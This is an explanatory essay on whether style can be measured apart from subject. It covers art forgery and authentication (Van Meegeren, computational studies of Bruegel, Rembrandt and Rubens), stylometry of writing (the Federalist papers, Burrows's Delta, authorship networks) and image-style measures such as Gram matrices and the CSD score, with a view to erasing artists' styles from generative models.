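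Van Meegeren chose his subject with equal care. Vermeer is known for quiet domestic interiors, but a few decades before, scholars had accepted an early religious picture as his, and some suspected he had painted more, perhaps under Caravaggio's influence. Van Meegeren painted a *Supper at Emmaus* with a composition close to one of Caravaggio's. He added familiar signs of Vermeer, including light from a window on the left, blue and yellow clothing, and bright points on the bread. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, an eminent authority on Dutch painting, hailed it as a Vermeer masterpiece. The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam bought it for more than half a million guilders. Van Meegeren sold several more religious "Vermeers" over the next few years, including one that ended up with Hermann Göring.

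Van Meegeren revealed his forgeries himself; connoisseurs had not caught him. In May 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he eventually defended himself by saying that he had painted it. He also confessed to painting the *Emmaus*, and painted another picture under guard to show that he could. A commission of experts found synthetic resin in the paint and artificial dirt in the cracks. A court convicted him in 1947 and sentenced him to one year, but he died before serving it.

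Some people went on believing in the *Emmaus* until 1968, when the chemist Bernard Keisch dated its white lead paint. Lyu, Rockmore and Farid (2004), in *A digital technique for art authentication*, call this a first use of mathematics in authenticating art. White lead contains lead-210, half of which decays every 22 years or so, and a little radium, which slowly produces more. Smelting the ore removes most of the radium, so the surplus lead-210 dies away until only the amount that the remaining radium can replace is left. If $A$ is the activity of the lead-210 today and $R$ that of the radium, the activity when the paint was $t$ years younger was

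$$A_0 = (A - R)\,2^{t/22} + R$$

In paint from Vermeer's time, $A$ and $R$ should be nearly equal. For the *Emmaus*, $A$ was about 8.5 and $R$ about 0.8 decays per minute per gram. If the paint were 300 years old ($t = 300$), the surplus $A - R$ would have started out about 12,700 times larger. That gives a starting activity of about 98,000, far too high for ordinary lead ore.

Viewers today often find it hard to believe that anyone took these pictures for Vermeers. Goodman explained why in *Languages of Art* (1968). An expert in 1940 judged a newly found Vermeer by comparing it with the accepted ones. Each forgery that passed joined the accepted set and widened it, so the next forgery had earlier forgeries to resemble. After van Meegeren confessed, historians moved the forgeries into a separate set under his name, and even a beginner could then tell the two sets apart by comparing them.

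In the debate about forgery, Goodman held that knowing one of two apparently identical pictures is a copy matters aesthetically even before anyone can see a difference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He argued that the knowledge gives viewers a reason to look for differences and trains them to see those they currently miss.

Goodman's account explains the later forgeries well but the *Emmaus* less well, because Bredius compared it with a set that contained no van Meegerens. Friedländer explains the *Emmaus* better. He thought each generation sees something different in an old master, so a forgery made to suit one generation stops convincing the next. Van Meegeren gave scholars of the 1930s the Vermeer they expected, and some later viewers have thought the faces look like film stars of that decade.

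Scholars are still revising the set of paintings accepted as Vermeer's. In 2022 the National Gallery of Art in Washington announced that its *Girl with a Flute* was by someone who had probably watched Vermeer paint but couldn't match him. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam borrowed the picture a few months later and hung it as a Vermeer. According to The Times (2025), the Rijksmuseum remarked that the National Gallery had studied four Vermeers while it had studied ten. In November 2026 the curator Adriaan Waiboer argued that two other accepted pictures, *The Love Letter* and *The Glass of Wine*, are pastiches by unidentified students. *Did Vermeer Really Paint "The Love Letter"?* (Nayyar, 2026) reports that Waiboer called the paint in *The Glass of Wine* "patchy and pasty". The set has fewer than 40 paintings, so removing even two would noticeably change what new candidates have to resemble.

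### Measuring the hand

With computers, researchers could compare works in a way that others could repeat. Lyu and colleagues compared eight authenticated landscape drawings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder with five imitations. They scanned slides of the drawings, discarded the colour so that the result would depend on the pen strokes, and cut the central part of each into 64 squares. They then used a wavelet decomposition to separate each square into fine and coarse detail running in different directions. For each square they recorded 72 numbers. Half measured how the detail was distributed, and the other half measured how badly each bit of detail could be predicted from its neighbours.

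Each drawing was now a cloud of 64 points. To compare two clouds $X$ and $Y$, Lyu and colleagues used the Hausdorff distance, which finds the point in either cloud that lies farthest from its nearest neighbour in the other:

$$H(X,Y) = \max\left\{\max_{x \in X}\min_{y \in Y} d(x,y),\ \max_{y \in Y}\min_{x \in X} d(x,y)\right\}$$

Lyu and colleagues then placed all 13 drawings in a three-dimensional space that preserved these distances as closely as possible. The genuine drawings lay between 0.17 and 0.90 from their common centre, and the imitations between 1.33 and 2.20. One imitation fell outside the genuine range even though it has the same subject as a genuine drawing, a mule caravan on a hillside. This is some evidence that an artist's hand can be separated from the subject. But 13 drawings is a very small sample, and they located the centre using drawings they already knew to be genuine,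 so they did not test whether the method could classify a drawing without being told its status.

Lyu and colleagues also compared six faces in a Madonna by Perugino, who ran workshops in Florence and Perugia. Three faces formed a cluster, with an average distance of 0.61 between them, and the other three lay far apart. The team took this as a sign of at least four hands, which matched some art historians' views.

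Recent work uses neural networks that learn which details to measure. *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of a single painter, combined a network with a curator's guidance and mapped the areas that most affected each answer. The collection held 311 Rembrandts and 1,014 works by other people, including 158 by his pupils. Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026) reports an accuracy of 91.5%, rising to 95.8% on pictures where the program was highly confident. For comparison, answering "not Rembrandt" every time would be right for about 77% of the collection.

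The network learned from scholars' attributions, which have changed over time. A century ago, scholars credited Rembrandt with 711 paintings. A committee of Dutch specialists had cut that to 250 by 1989, and it later restored about 90. A network trained on the 1989 list would have learned a narrower version of Rembrandt's style, and its accuracy might have looked just as good.

Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution*, worked with much less material. They had 85 paintings by Rubens and 56 by others, which they cut into squares about ten centimetres across. Five networks scored each square, and the average over a picture had to pass 0.608 to count as Rubens. On 14 paintings kept back for testing, they report an accuracy of about 85%, or roughly two mistakes. They also discuss several individual pictures:

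| Painting | Usual attribution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| *Aurora Abducting Cephalus* | Rubens, a late oil sketch | 0.672 |
| *Samson and Delilah* | Rubens, about 1609–11 | 0.655 |
| *Head of a Young Man* | Rubens, 1601–02 | 0.431 |
| *Duke of Buckingham* | Rubens's studio, after a lost original | 0.341 |
| *Charles I* | Anthony van Dyck | 0.288 |

Afifi and colleagues treat the low score for the Buckingham portrait as support for the view that it is a studio copy, but they attribute the low score for the *Head* to a fault in their training data, which had few close-up heads and came mostly from the 1610s to the 1640s. Both readings may be right, but they could not have chosen between these explanations from the score alone. They also attribute the van Dyck result partly to the painting's symmetrical composition, which is odd because their networks processed only small squares of each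 painting.

Another group, at Case Western Reserve University, mapped the ridges and grooves in the paint of two El Grecos, detail that a photograph doesn't normally show, and analysed patches about a centimetre wide. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they had first trained their system on 25 paintings by nine art students, so they knew for certain who had made each one. Scholars had attributed parts of *The Baptism of Christ*, one of El Greco's last works, to other painters, but the analysis attributed some of those parts to El Greco himself.

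### When software and specialists disagree

Three versions of *The Lute Player* survive. Art historians have generally accepted the ones in the Hermitage and the Wildenstein Collection as Caravaggio's, and regarded the one from Badminton House in England as a copy. In September 2025 the Swiss company Art Recognition reported an 85.7% probability that Caravaggio painted the Badminton version, according to The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy* (2025). The company also classed the Wildenstein version as a likely copy, with less certainty. Keith Christiansen, a former curator at the Metropolitan Museum, disputed both results.

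Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* reports that the company trains a separate model for each artist, using both accepted pictures and similar ones by other people, including copies, known forgeries and AI-generated imitations. Friedländer could not fully explain his judgments, and Carina Popovici, who runs the company, admits that nobody is sure how its models reach their answers either.

A score of 85.7% describes how a picture compares with two training sets. It shouldn't be read as the probability that the attribution is right, which also depends on how many such pictures are genuine. Suppose that 5 in every 100 submitted pictures are genuine, as with Schiele, and that a program is right 90% of the time on genuine and false pictures alike. On average, it would accept 4.5 genuine pictures and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of the pictures it accepted would be genuine. The odds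 for a particular *Lute Player* may be much better, but they can't be calculated from the program's output alone.

Programs also disagree with each other. Art Recognition gave *Samson and Delilah* a 91% chance of not being by Rubens, whereas Afifi and colleagues' networks narrowly classified it as his. The National Gallery in London, which owns the picture, says that no Rubens specialist has doubted that he painted it. In 2023 researchers at the University of Bradford used facial recognition to conclude that a disputed Madonna was "undoubtedly" linked to Raphael, but Art Recognition gave it an 85% chance of not being by him.

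One problem is that a method may measure a feature that is barely visible in a given painter's work. *AI on Van Eyck* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) reported that the AI firm Art Recognition had found no sign of Jan van Eyck's brushstrokes in either version of his *Saint Francis*. The art historian Maximiliaan Martens objected that van Eyck's brushstrokes are barely visible (Artnet News, *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm*). Till-Holger Borchert, another van Eyck scholar, thought the result could be consistent with paintings made in van Eyck's studio.

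### The hand and the look

Experts often identify a painter's hand by traits other than those the public associates with the style. Morelli used earlobes, Lyu and colleagues discarded colour, and the El Greco team studied ridges too fine to see from across a room. Famous traits are less useful for telling a master's work from that of pupils and forgers, because they copy them. But Art Recognition's models also use colour and composition, and connoisseurs have always considered quality.

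A genuine painting can lack the look its artist is famous for. Scholars long disputed the authenticity of a Van Gogh portrait in Oslo because its colours are unusually dull. Art Recognition gave it a 97% chance of being genuine, and museum experts also concluded it was genuine, based on technical analysis and his letters. They attributed the dull colours to his state of mind. Anyone who judged the portrait by the saturated blue and yellow that image generators produce when given his name would have rejected it.

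A workshop picture can have a master's style without being painted by his hand. Rubens designed compositions, let assistants carry them out, and sometimes finished the important parts himself. He charged twice as much for a picture of his own as for one from the workshop, so his clients knew the difference. But the assistants were supposed to paint like Rubens, and he could teach them to do it well enough that a good studio picture looks like one of his to most museum visitors.

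A generator probably learns something closer to what the assistants learned. Many versions of Stable Diffusion worked with pictures 512 pixels wide. A canvas a metre across, shrunk to that width, has about one pixel for every two millimetres. That is a tenth of the linear detail Afifi and colleagues used, and none of the measured relief is kept. Close-up photographs would give a model more, but much of what connoisseurs call the hand may never have reached it. This is mildly good news for a developer answering a complaint like McKernan's, which is mainly about the look.

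An artist's style also changes over a career. Rubens painted *Head of a Young Man* in his early twenties and *Samson and Delilah*, which borrows from Michelangelo and Caravaggio, soon after he returned from Italy. The art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that an artist may wake up one day and work differently. A network trained mainly on the mature Rubens classified the early head as not his. Similarly, an erasure aimed at his mature style could leave the model able to imitate his early work.

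## Can a writer's style be measured apart from the subject?

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, developed mainly to decide who wrote disputed texts. Stylometrists look for habits that writers don't notice in themselves, such as their use of small grammatical words, much as the connoisseur Morelli looked at how painters painted earlobes. A program that recognises Herman Melville by his whaling ships has detected his subject rather than his style. A developer who removed everything that program relied on would take whaling out of the model and might leave Melville's way of writing intact.

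### Why count "the" and "upon"?

Stylometrists divide words roughly into content words, such as nouns, main verbs and most adjectives, and function words, such as "the", "of", "by" and "and", which mostly hold sentences together. Function words are so common that even a short essay contains hundreds. They mean little on their own, so how often they appear should depend less on the topic, and writers choose them largely without thinking. Programming Historian adds that forgers find a writer's use of them very hard to copy. Researchers have no agreed list of function words. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, note that some use a fixed list while others take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their collection.

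The best-known study of function words concerns the *Federalist* papers. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays under the name Publius, urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were slow to say which essays they had written, perhaps because some contradicted positions they took later. The lists that eventually appeared in their names disagreed about who wrote 12 of the essays.

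Hamilton and Madison are hard to tell apart just by reading them. Both wrote in the same complicated, oratorical manner, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted individual words instead. They were encouraged by the historian Douglass Adair, who had noticed that "while" and "whilst" separated the two men quite well. They had a computer for the calculations but no electronic text, so according to *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (2025), they cut a printed copy into individual words and counted those.

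Some words did not help distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's. Both men used "war" anywhere from zero to more than 14 times per thousand words, depending on whether an essay discussed armies or voting. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per 6,000.

To see how a count becomes evidence, suppose that a word turns up at random, on average $\lambda$ times in an essay. The probability of finding it exactly $x$ times is

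$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}$$

At the rates above, an essay of 2,000 words should contain about six "upon"s if Hamilton wrote it and a third of one if Madison did. The probability of finding none is $e^{-6}$, about 1 in 400, for Hamilton and $e^{-1/3}$, about 72%, for Madison. So an essay of that length with no "upon" favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

Mosteller and Wallace combined ratios of this kind for 30 words. They found that some words cluster more than the formula predicts, so they put more trust in the negative binomial, a distribution that makes extreme counts more probable. For one of Hamilton's essays, switching between the two distributions changed the odds by a factor of 22,000.

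They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. After they had corrected for the method's tendency to exaggerate, the weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1, and the next weakest was No. 56, at 800 to 1. The odds for the other ten were much larger, but Mosteller and Wallace warned against taking them at face value, because the calculation ignores possibilities such as Madison heavily revising an essay that Hamilton had drafted. (They thought this unlikely.)

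In a simpler analysis in the same study, Mosteller and Wallace chose 20 words using half of the writings whose authors they knew, then tested them on the other half, which included a long work by Madison on neutral trade. "Upon" separated the authors slightly better on the new material than on the old. The words they had marked in advance as probably tied to a subject separated the authors by 1.3 standard deviations on the first half but only 0.3 on the second. This is good evidence that function words carry over to new subjects better than content words do, though it doesn't show that all of them do. Mosteller and Wallace thought pronouns and auxiliary verbs were dangerously dependent on topic, and Suddaby and Ross removed pronouns from much of their analysis for the same reason.

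### Burrows's Delta

The *Federalist* method needs a lot of statistical work for each new case. In 2002 John Burrows, a literary scholar, proposed a much simpler measure that works with any number of candidates. Burrows's Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardised word frequencies of two texts. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, build two newer measures on it. If the texts have standardised scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ on the $n$ words counted, then

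$$\Delta = \frac{|x_1-y_1| + |x_2-y_2| + \dots + |x_n-y_n|}{n}$$

Researchers score a word by taking its share of the words in a text, subtracting the average share across the collection, and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the word's share of the text is half a standard deviation above average.

Suppose that a disputed text scores (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) on three words. Author A scores (0.7, −0.8, 0.0) and author B scores (−1.1, 0.6, 0.9). The distances are

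$$\Delta_A = \frac{0.2+0.2+0.2}{3} = 0.2, \qquad \Delta_B = \frac{1.6+1.6+0.7}{3} = 1.3$$

so the text is much closer to A. In practice researchers use a hundred words or more.

Standardising word frequencies keeps very common words such as "the" from dominating the measure. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) found in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* that without this step, words outside the 100 most frequent hardly affected the result, and the measure grouped novels by author much less accurately.

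Delta always ranks one candidate as the nearest, even if none of them wrote the text. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes a trial on 32 long poems, half of them by poets who were not among the candidates. Delta picked the right poet for 15 of the 16 poems by candidates and correctly placed 15 of the other 16 outside the set. Evert and colleagues later tried several versions of Delta on 75 novels in each of three languages, three by each of 25 authors. The best version grouped most novels with others by the same author. They also remarked that nobody has a clear theory of why Delta works so well.

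Researchers who mainly want accuracy now tend to train classifiers on examples from each candidate, but Delta remains popular for exploring a collection, partly because its results are easy to inspect. Pronin and Kazartsev break a distance down into the contribution of each word. In the example above, the first two words supply 3.2 of the 3.9 points that separate the text from B. A critic can check whether the largest contributions come from function words like "upon" or subject words like "whale".

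That check becomes more important as the list grows. In the English novels that Evert and colleagues used, the most frequent words were "the", "and" and "to", but those ranked 901 to 905 included "gold", "sky" and "Robert". So a version of Delta that uses a thousand words also measures some subject matter.

Even a pure count of function words may not measure style as philosophers understand it. Goodman would probably have classed Madison's rate of "by" with his own statistic about second words, as a mark of the author but not part of the style. Few readers can have noticed that rate. A language model could lose everything readers recognise as Madison's voice and still use "by" as often as he did, or it could keep the voice and use "by" at a different rate.

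### Same author or same topic?

Newer systems use a neural network instead of a list of words. Researchers train the network on pairs of texts until it gives similar embeddings to texts by the same author. But authors tend to return to their favourite topics, so the network can score well by detecting topic rather than style. For example, it could match two posts by the same person because both are about knitting.

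Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured this effect using posts from 100 Reddit communities. They gave a network one post and had it choose which of two others was by the same author. A network trained in the ordinary way was right 77% of the time when the wrong answer was a random post. Its accuracy fell to 59% when the wrong answer came from the same conversation as the first post, which made the topic less helpful. Guessing would give 50%, so the network lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

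They then trained networks on the harder trials, in which the wrong answer always came from the same conversation. These networks scored 68% on the hard trials and 70% on the easy ones, so they depended much less on topic. But content can still provide some clues. If one text in a conversation contains "my husband" and another contains "my wife", different people probably wrote them, whatever the prose is like.

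Another of their tests set style directly against content. Given an informal sentence, for example, the network had to match its style by choosing an informal sentence about something else over a formal paraphrase. It chose correctly 5% of the time before the authorship training and 42% after the best training. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best network chose the sentence with matching content more often than the one with matching style. Wegmann and colleagues point out that the test is severe, because a paraphrase shares many words with the original.

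It mostly learned small traits. It grouped together posts with no final full stop, posts with "didnt" for "didn't", and posts with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. The shape of the apostrophe may have more to do with the writer's phone than with their style.

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, got a more encouraging result. They hid every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb in the training texts, nearly half of all the words, and found that in most cases the resulting networks matched authors almost as well. Much of what identifies an author must therefore lie outside the content words. Their networks also had more text to work with, since they compared batches of 16 comments or reviews, whereas Wegmann and colleagues used single posts. But Wang and colleagues know of no way to remove all the content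 from a document while keeping its style, and they doubt it is possible.

A change of genre can cause trouble too. When Suddaby and Ross compared *Frankenstein* with the writings of Mary Shelley and her husband Percy, they left out Percy's prose essays. These differed so much from his novels that including them made the attributions less accurate. (They concluded that Mary wrote the book.)

### Recent attempts to separate them

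One approach uses a language model to hold the content fixed. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) first have a model rewrite each text in a neutral style. To compare a disputed text $t_2$ with a known text $t_1$, they show a second model the neutral and original versions of $t_1$, followed by the neutral version of $t_2$. They then compute how probable the model finds the actual wording of $t_2$:

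$$\text{score}(t_2 \mid t_1) = \log P\,[\,t_2 \mid N(t_2);\ t_1, N(t_1)\,]$$

where $N$ stands for the neutral rewriting. The neutral version already supplies the content, so a high score should mean that the known text helped the model to predict the style. On one collection of fan fiction the method named the right author for 89% of texts, compared with 76% for the best rival. On a collection of company emails it managed only 21% to 24%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

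The neutral rewriting is the weak point. Miralles-González and colleagues accept that a neutral style may not exist and defend the step only because it works. If the rewriting drops a detail, that detail can affect the score as if it were part of the style. They call it an open question whether style and content can be separated at all, and cite a study by Mikros and Argiri in which many supposedly neutral features varied with the topic.

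In *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) use one part of a network to encode a document's style and another to encode its content. A third part has to reconstruct the document from the two codes. They train the network on difficult pairs, such as texts by one author on unrelated topics and texts by different authors on the same topic.

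The system's score depends on how high it ranks the right author. A score of 100 means always first, and 50 would mean always second. On single documents from five very different sources, including board-game reviews and posts about literature, the system scored 47.3, against 36.6 for the best earlier method. A version with one shared encoder scored 44.5, so keeping the codes separate helps but accounts for only a small part of the gain on this measure. The system scored 97.0 on Amazon reviews, but that test pooled several reviews by each author, so changes of topic can't explain the whole gap between the two scores.

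The design also assumes that style and content are statistically independent, but Goodman counted his two historians' choice of subject as part of their style. If he was right, a network that separated style from content perfectly would discard part of each historian's style along with the subject.

### Eight authors, with parts of the text hidden

*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a text identify its author. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch for each of eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. The models were reduced versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. The researchers trained each one on 643,041 tokens of its author's work and held back one book.

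They then measured how badly each model predicted the held-back books, using the average loss per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A lower loss means better prediction. Stropkay and colleagues trained every model to a loss of about 3.0 on its own training text, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 5%. They then assigned each held-back book to the author whose model had the lowest loss on it. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random selections, and every assignment was correct.

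Subject matter could explain some of this, since the prepared texts kept characters' names and settings. The best check is comparing Baum, who began the Oz series, with Thompson, who continued it. Their books share a world and many characters, but the models still distinguished them. For each author, the models also correctly attributed a book from outside the series. The fifteenth Oz book was first published under Baum's name, but scholars now generally credit it to Thompson, and Thompson's model predicted it better than Baum's did.

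Stropkay and colleagues next trained new models on altered texts. In one version they replaced every function word with the same placeholder, leaving only the content words. In another they replaced the content words and left the function words. In a third they replaced every word with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". The table shows when an author's model predicted that author's held-back text better than other people's, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

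| Author | Whole text | Content words only | Function words only | Parts of speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Baum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dickens | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fitzgerald | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Melville | yes | no | no | no |
| Thompson | yes | no | yes | no |
| Twain | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wells | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The models identified six of the eight authors from content words alone, five from function words and three from parts of speech. These figures cannot be compared with the perfect score on whole texts, because that score counted correct matches and the table counts clear gaps in prediction. They are also not strong evidence that content words identify authors better than function words do. Dickens only just missed the threshold on function words, and the difference between the two across all eight authors was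 not statistically significant.

The results differed between authors. Function words distinguished Thompson but not Austen, who stood out through vocabulary and the order of parts of speech. Melville stood out clearly in the whole text but in none of the altered versions. Several weak signals may add up in his case, or his style may lie in how he combines particular content words and function words, which every altered version destroys.

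This suggests that an author's style shows in several features of the writing at once, and that the important ones differ from author to author. Training a language model to avoid Wells's favourite vocabulary would leave his function words and his grammar, either of which was enough to identify him here. There may also be no general rule for which words to target, since one that suited Austen would miss much of what distinguishes Thompson.

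The experiment supports only limited conclusions because it covered only eight authors, all writing in English in overlapping periods, and used models that were tiny by current standards. A larger model might find a pattern in Melville's grammar that these missed. The placeholders also mark where words were hidden, so the "content words only" texts still show the positions of the function words.

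The result for parts of speech may be too low for another reason. A text made of a few dozen tags is far easier to predict than English, so a model could reach a loss of 3.0 after learning little more than how common each tag is. If training stopped near that loss, the models may not have learned the finer habits of grammar that might have separated the authors.

### Hiding a style and borrowing one

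All these methods work best on writers who are not trying to disguise their style. A pen name alone is poor protection because the writer's habits stay the same. Suddaby and Ross mention that stylometry helped show that J. K. Rowling wrote a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith.

In experiments where volunteers with no special training deliberately disguised their writing or imitated a well-known novelist, standard attribution methods did little better than guessing. This casts doubt on the idea that writers can't consciously control their use of function words. However, the passages were short, and a disguise is presumably harder to keep up for a whole novel. Researchers can also often detect that a text is disguised, even when they can't identify the writer.

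Imitating another writer is harder than hiding one's own style, because an imitator has to adopt the other writer's habits as well as drop their own. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, reports that Burrows's unpublished work gave grounds for optimism about detecting literary forgers by their use of very common words. Stropkay and colleagues are less confident about methods like their own, which use a language model. They suspect that an imitator could fool a language model more easily than a method that counts subtle habits, because the model also responds to the conspicuous features that imitators copy.

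Changing a few words makes little difference to a method that combines evidence from many. When Hamilton prepared a book edition of the *Federalist*, he added "whilst", a word that normally points to Madison, to one of the disputed essays. Mosteller and Wallace found that the odds still overwhelmingly favored Madison without it. To disguise their style, writers have to change many habits at once, which the volunteers evidently managed over a few hundred words.

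Writers who disguise their style in a stylometric test can presumably still write in their usual way afterward. Similarly, if a language model's output no longer matches a novelist's word frequencies, the model may have lost the style, or it may only be writing differently for the prompts in the test.

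## How does an image model represent a style?

The first influential measure of style to use an image network records which visual features occur together in a picture and ignores where they are, much as Burrows's Delta, a measure of writing style, ignores the order of words. Newer measures learn which features to use from labelled pictures, and other researchers have searched inside generators for the parts that produce a style. Removing a style requires the generator to hold it in a form that a developer can change without changing much else, and a network's ability to recognise the style doesn't guarantee this.

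### Style as correlations

In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge repainted a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of *The Starry Night*, Munch's *The Scream* and several other paintings. They used VGG, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs.

A network like VGG passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the picture. One might respond to diagonal edges and another to patches of yellow. Engineers call each map a channel. Gatys and colleagues took the responses in one of the higher layers as the picture's content, because these largely fix the objects and their arrangement but leave the exact pixels open. For style, they measured how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same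 positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $k$. The table of all these sums is called a Gram matrix.

Suppose that a tiny picture has three positions, and that two channels respond with (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Then

$$G_{11} = 1+0+4 = 5, \qquad G_{22} = 0+1+1 = 2, \qquad G_{12} = 0+0+2 = 2$$

Moving the third position to the front in both channels gives (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The sums contain the same terms in a different order, so the entries are still 5, 2 and 2. If only one channel moves, giving (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), $G_{12}$ falls to 1 because the channels overlap less. If the first channel detects swirls and the second detects yellow, the matrix records how much yellow swirl the picture contains, but not where it is.

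This loss is deliberate. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the method, explains that a texture is by definition the same all over, so a description of it should ignore position. Filters in higher layers respond to larger patches, so their Gram matrices can still capture a whole swirl or a group of neighbouring strokes. But they can't capture the layout of the canvas, such as the single figure near a window that Vermeer often painted.

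To combine a photograph with a painting, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the result matched the photograph's content and the painting's Gram matrices. When they weighted style heavily, the riverfront in the photograph turned into painted texture, and when they weighted content heavily, the painting's style faded.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge described the two representations as well separable, but they were more cautious about style itself in their follow-up paper, *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They point out that style might include composition and the choice of subject, so it is unclear whether anyone can completely separate style from content. They give the example that nobody can render a picture in the style of *The Starry Night* without shapes that resemble the stars. Goodman would have agreed about the choice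 of subject, which the Gram matrix leaves out.

Gram matrices are an incomplete description even of texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "blotchy", "striped" and "woven". A program grouped the pictures by their Gram matrices, and the paper measured how much the groups revealed about the human categories. A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits. The best of 12 networks gave about 2.7, roughly enough to narrow 47 categories down to seven. Researchers still use Gram matrices for textures, and *GramStatTexNet* (2026) applies the method to simpler filters that are easier to interpret.

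### A score trained on artists' names

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a network to measure how similar two pictures are in style. They collected 511,921 web pictures whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 tags, mostly names of artists, movements and media. Their network, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), turns each picture into an embedding. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

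Training pulls pictures with a shared tag together and pushes the rest apart. If pictures $i$ and $j$ share a tag, the loss for that pair is essentially

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers the other pictures in the same batch and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is small when $i$ is much closer to $j$ than to the others.

A second part of the training teaches the network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of a single picture. When networks are trained this way for object recognition, the copies usually have changed colours or added blur, so the networks learn to ignore both. Somepalli and colleagues used only flips, rotations and changes of size, so CSD learns to treat a picture and its upside-down copy as having the same style but remains sensitive to colour and sharpness.

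They tested CSD on 80,096 pictures by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. The picture CSD rated most similar to a given one was by the same artist 64.6% of the time. The figure was 59.4% for the version of CLIP they started from, 25.9% for Gram matrices from one layer of VGG, and 0.09% for random guessing. CSD often confused Monet with his fellow Impressionists Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, and Picasso with Georges Braque. Most of its mistakes stayed within the right movement, so a large part of what it measures must be style shared across a movement.

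To measure how well a generator imitates an artist, Somepalli and colleagues average the embeddings of the artist's paintings and compare each generated picture's embedding with the average. They looked through the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced for 96 artists and proposed two thresholds. A similarity score below 0.5 indicates that the artist's style is absent, and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Scores in between are inconclusive.

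They call these thresholds a hypothesis, and they did not measure how often either one is wrong. A score of 0.8 means that the two embeddings are about 37 degrees apart, not that there is an 80% chance the style is present or that 80% of the style is present. The 96 artists came mostly from WikiArt, with a few popular contemporary artists added, so the thresholds may not suit an illustrator like McKernan. Because CSD confuses members of the same movement, a competent Art Nouveau picture might score well against McKernan's average without looking much like McKernan's work.

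The score also works poorly on other kinds of art. Jia and colleagues found that on Chinese art, the picture CSD placed nearest was by the right artist only 37.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP. Training on captioned pictures from the web had apparently made the network worse at styles the captions covered poorly.

The similarities CSD measures may also differ from those viewers notice. In a small study, CSD did better than 30 people without special training at picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth. That helps with attribution, but McKernan's clients are more like those 30 people than like CSD. A model from which a style has been erased could therefore fail the CSD test because of similarities that no client would notice.

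One result gives some support to the low end of the scale. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored poorly for the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and Somepalli and colleagues learned only afterwards of a press report that his work had been left out of its training data. But they had prompted the model with his name, so the low score could mean either that the model lacks his style or that it no longer connects the style with his name. The second explanation is plausible because the first and second generations of Stable Diffusion have different text encoders, as Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

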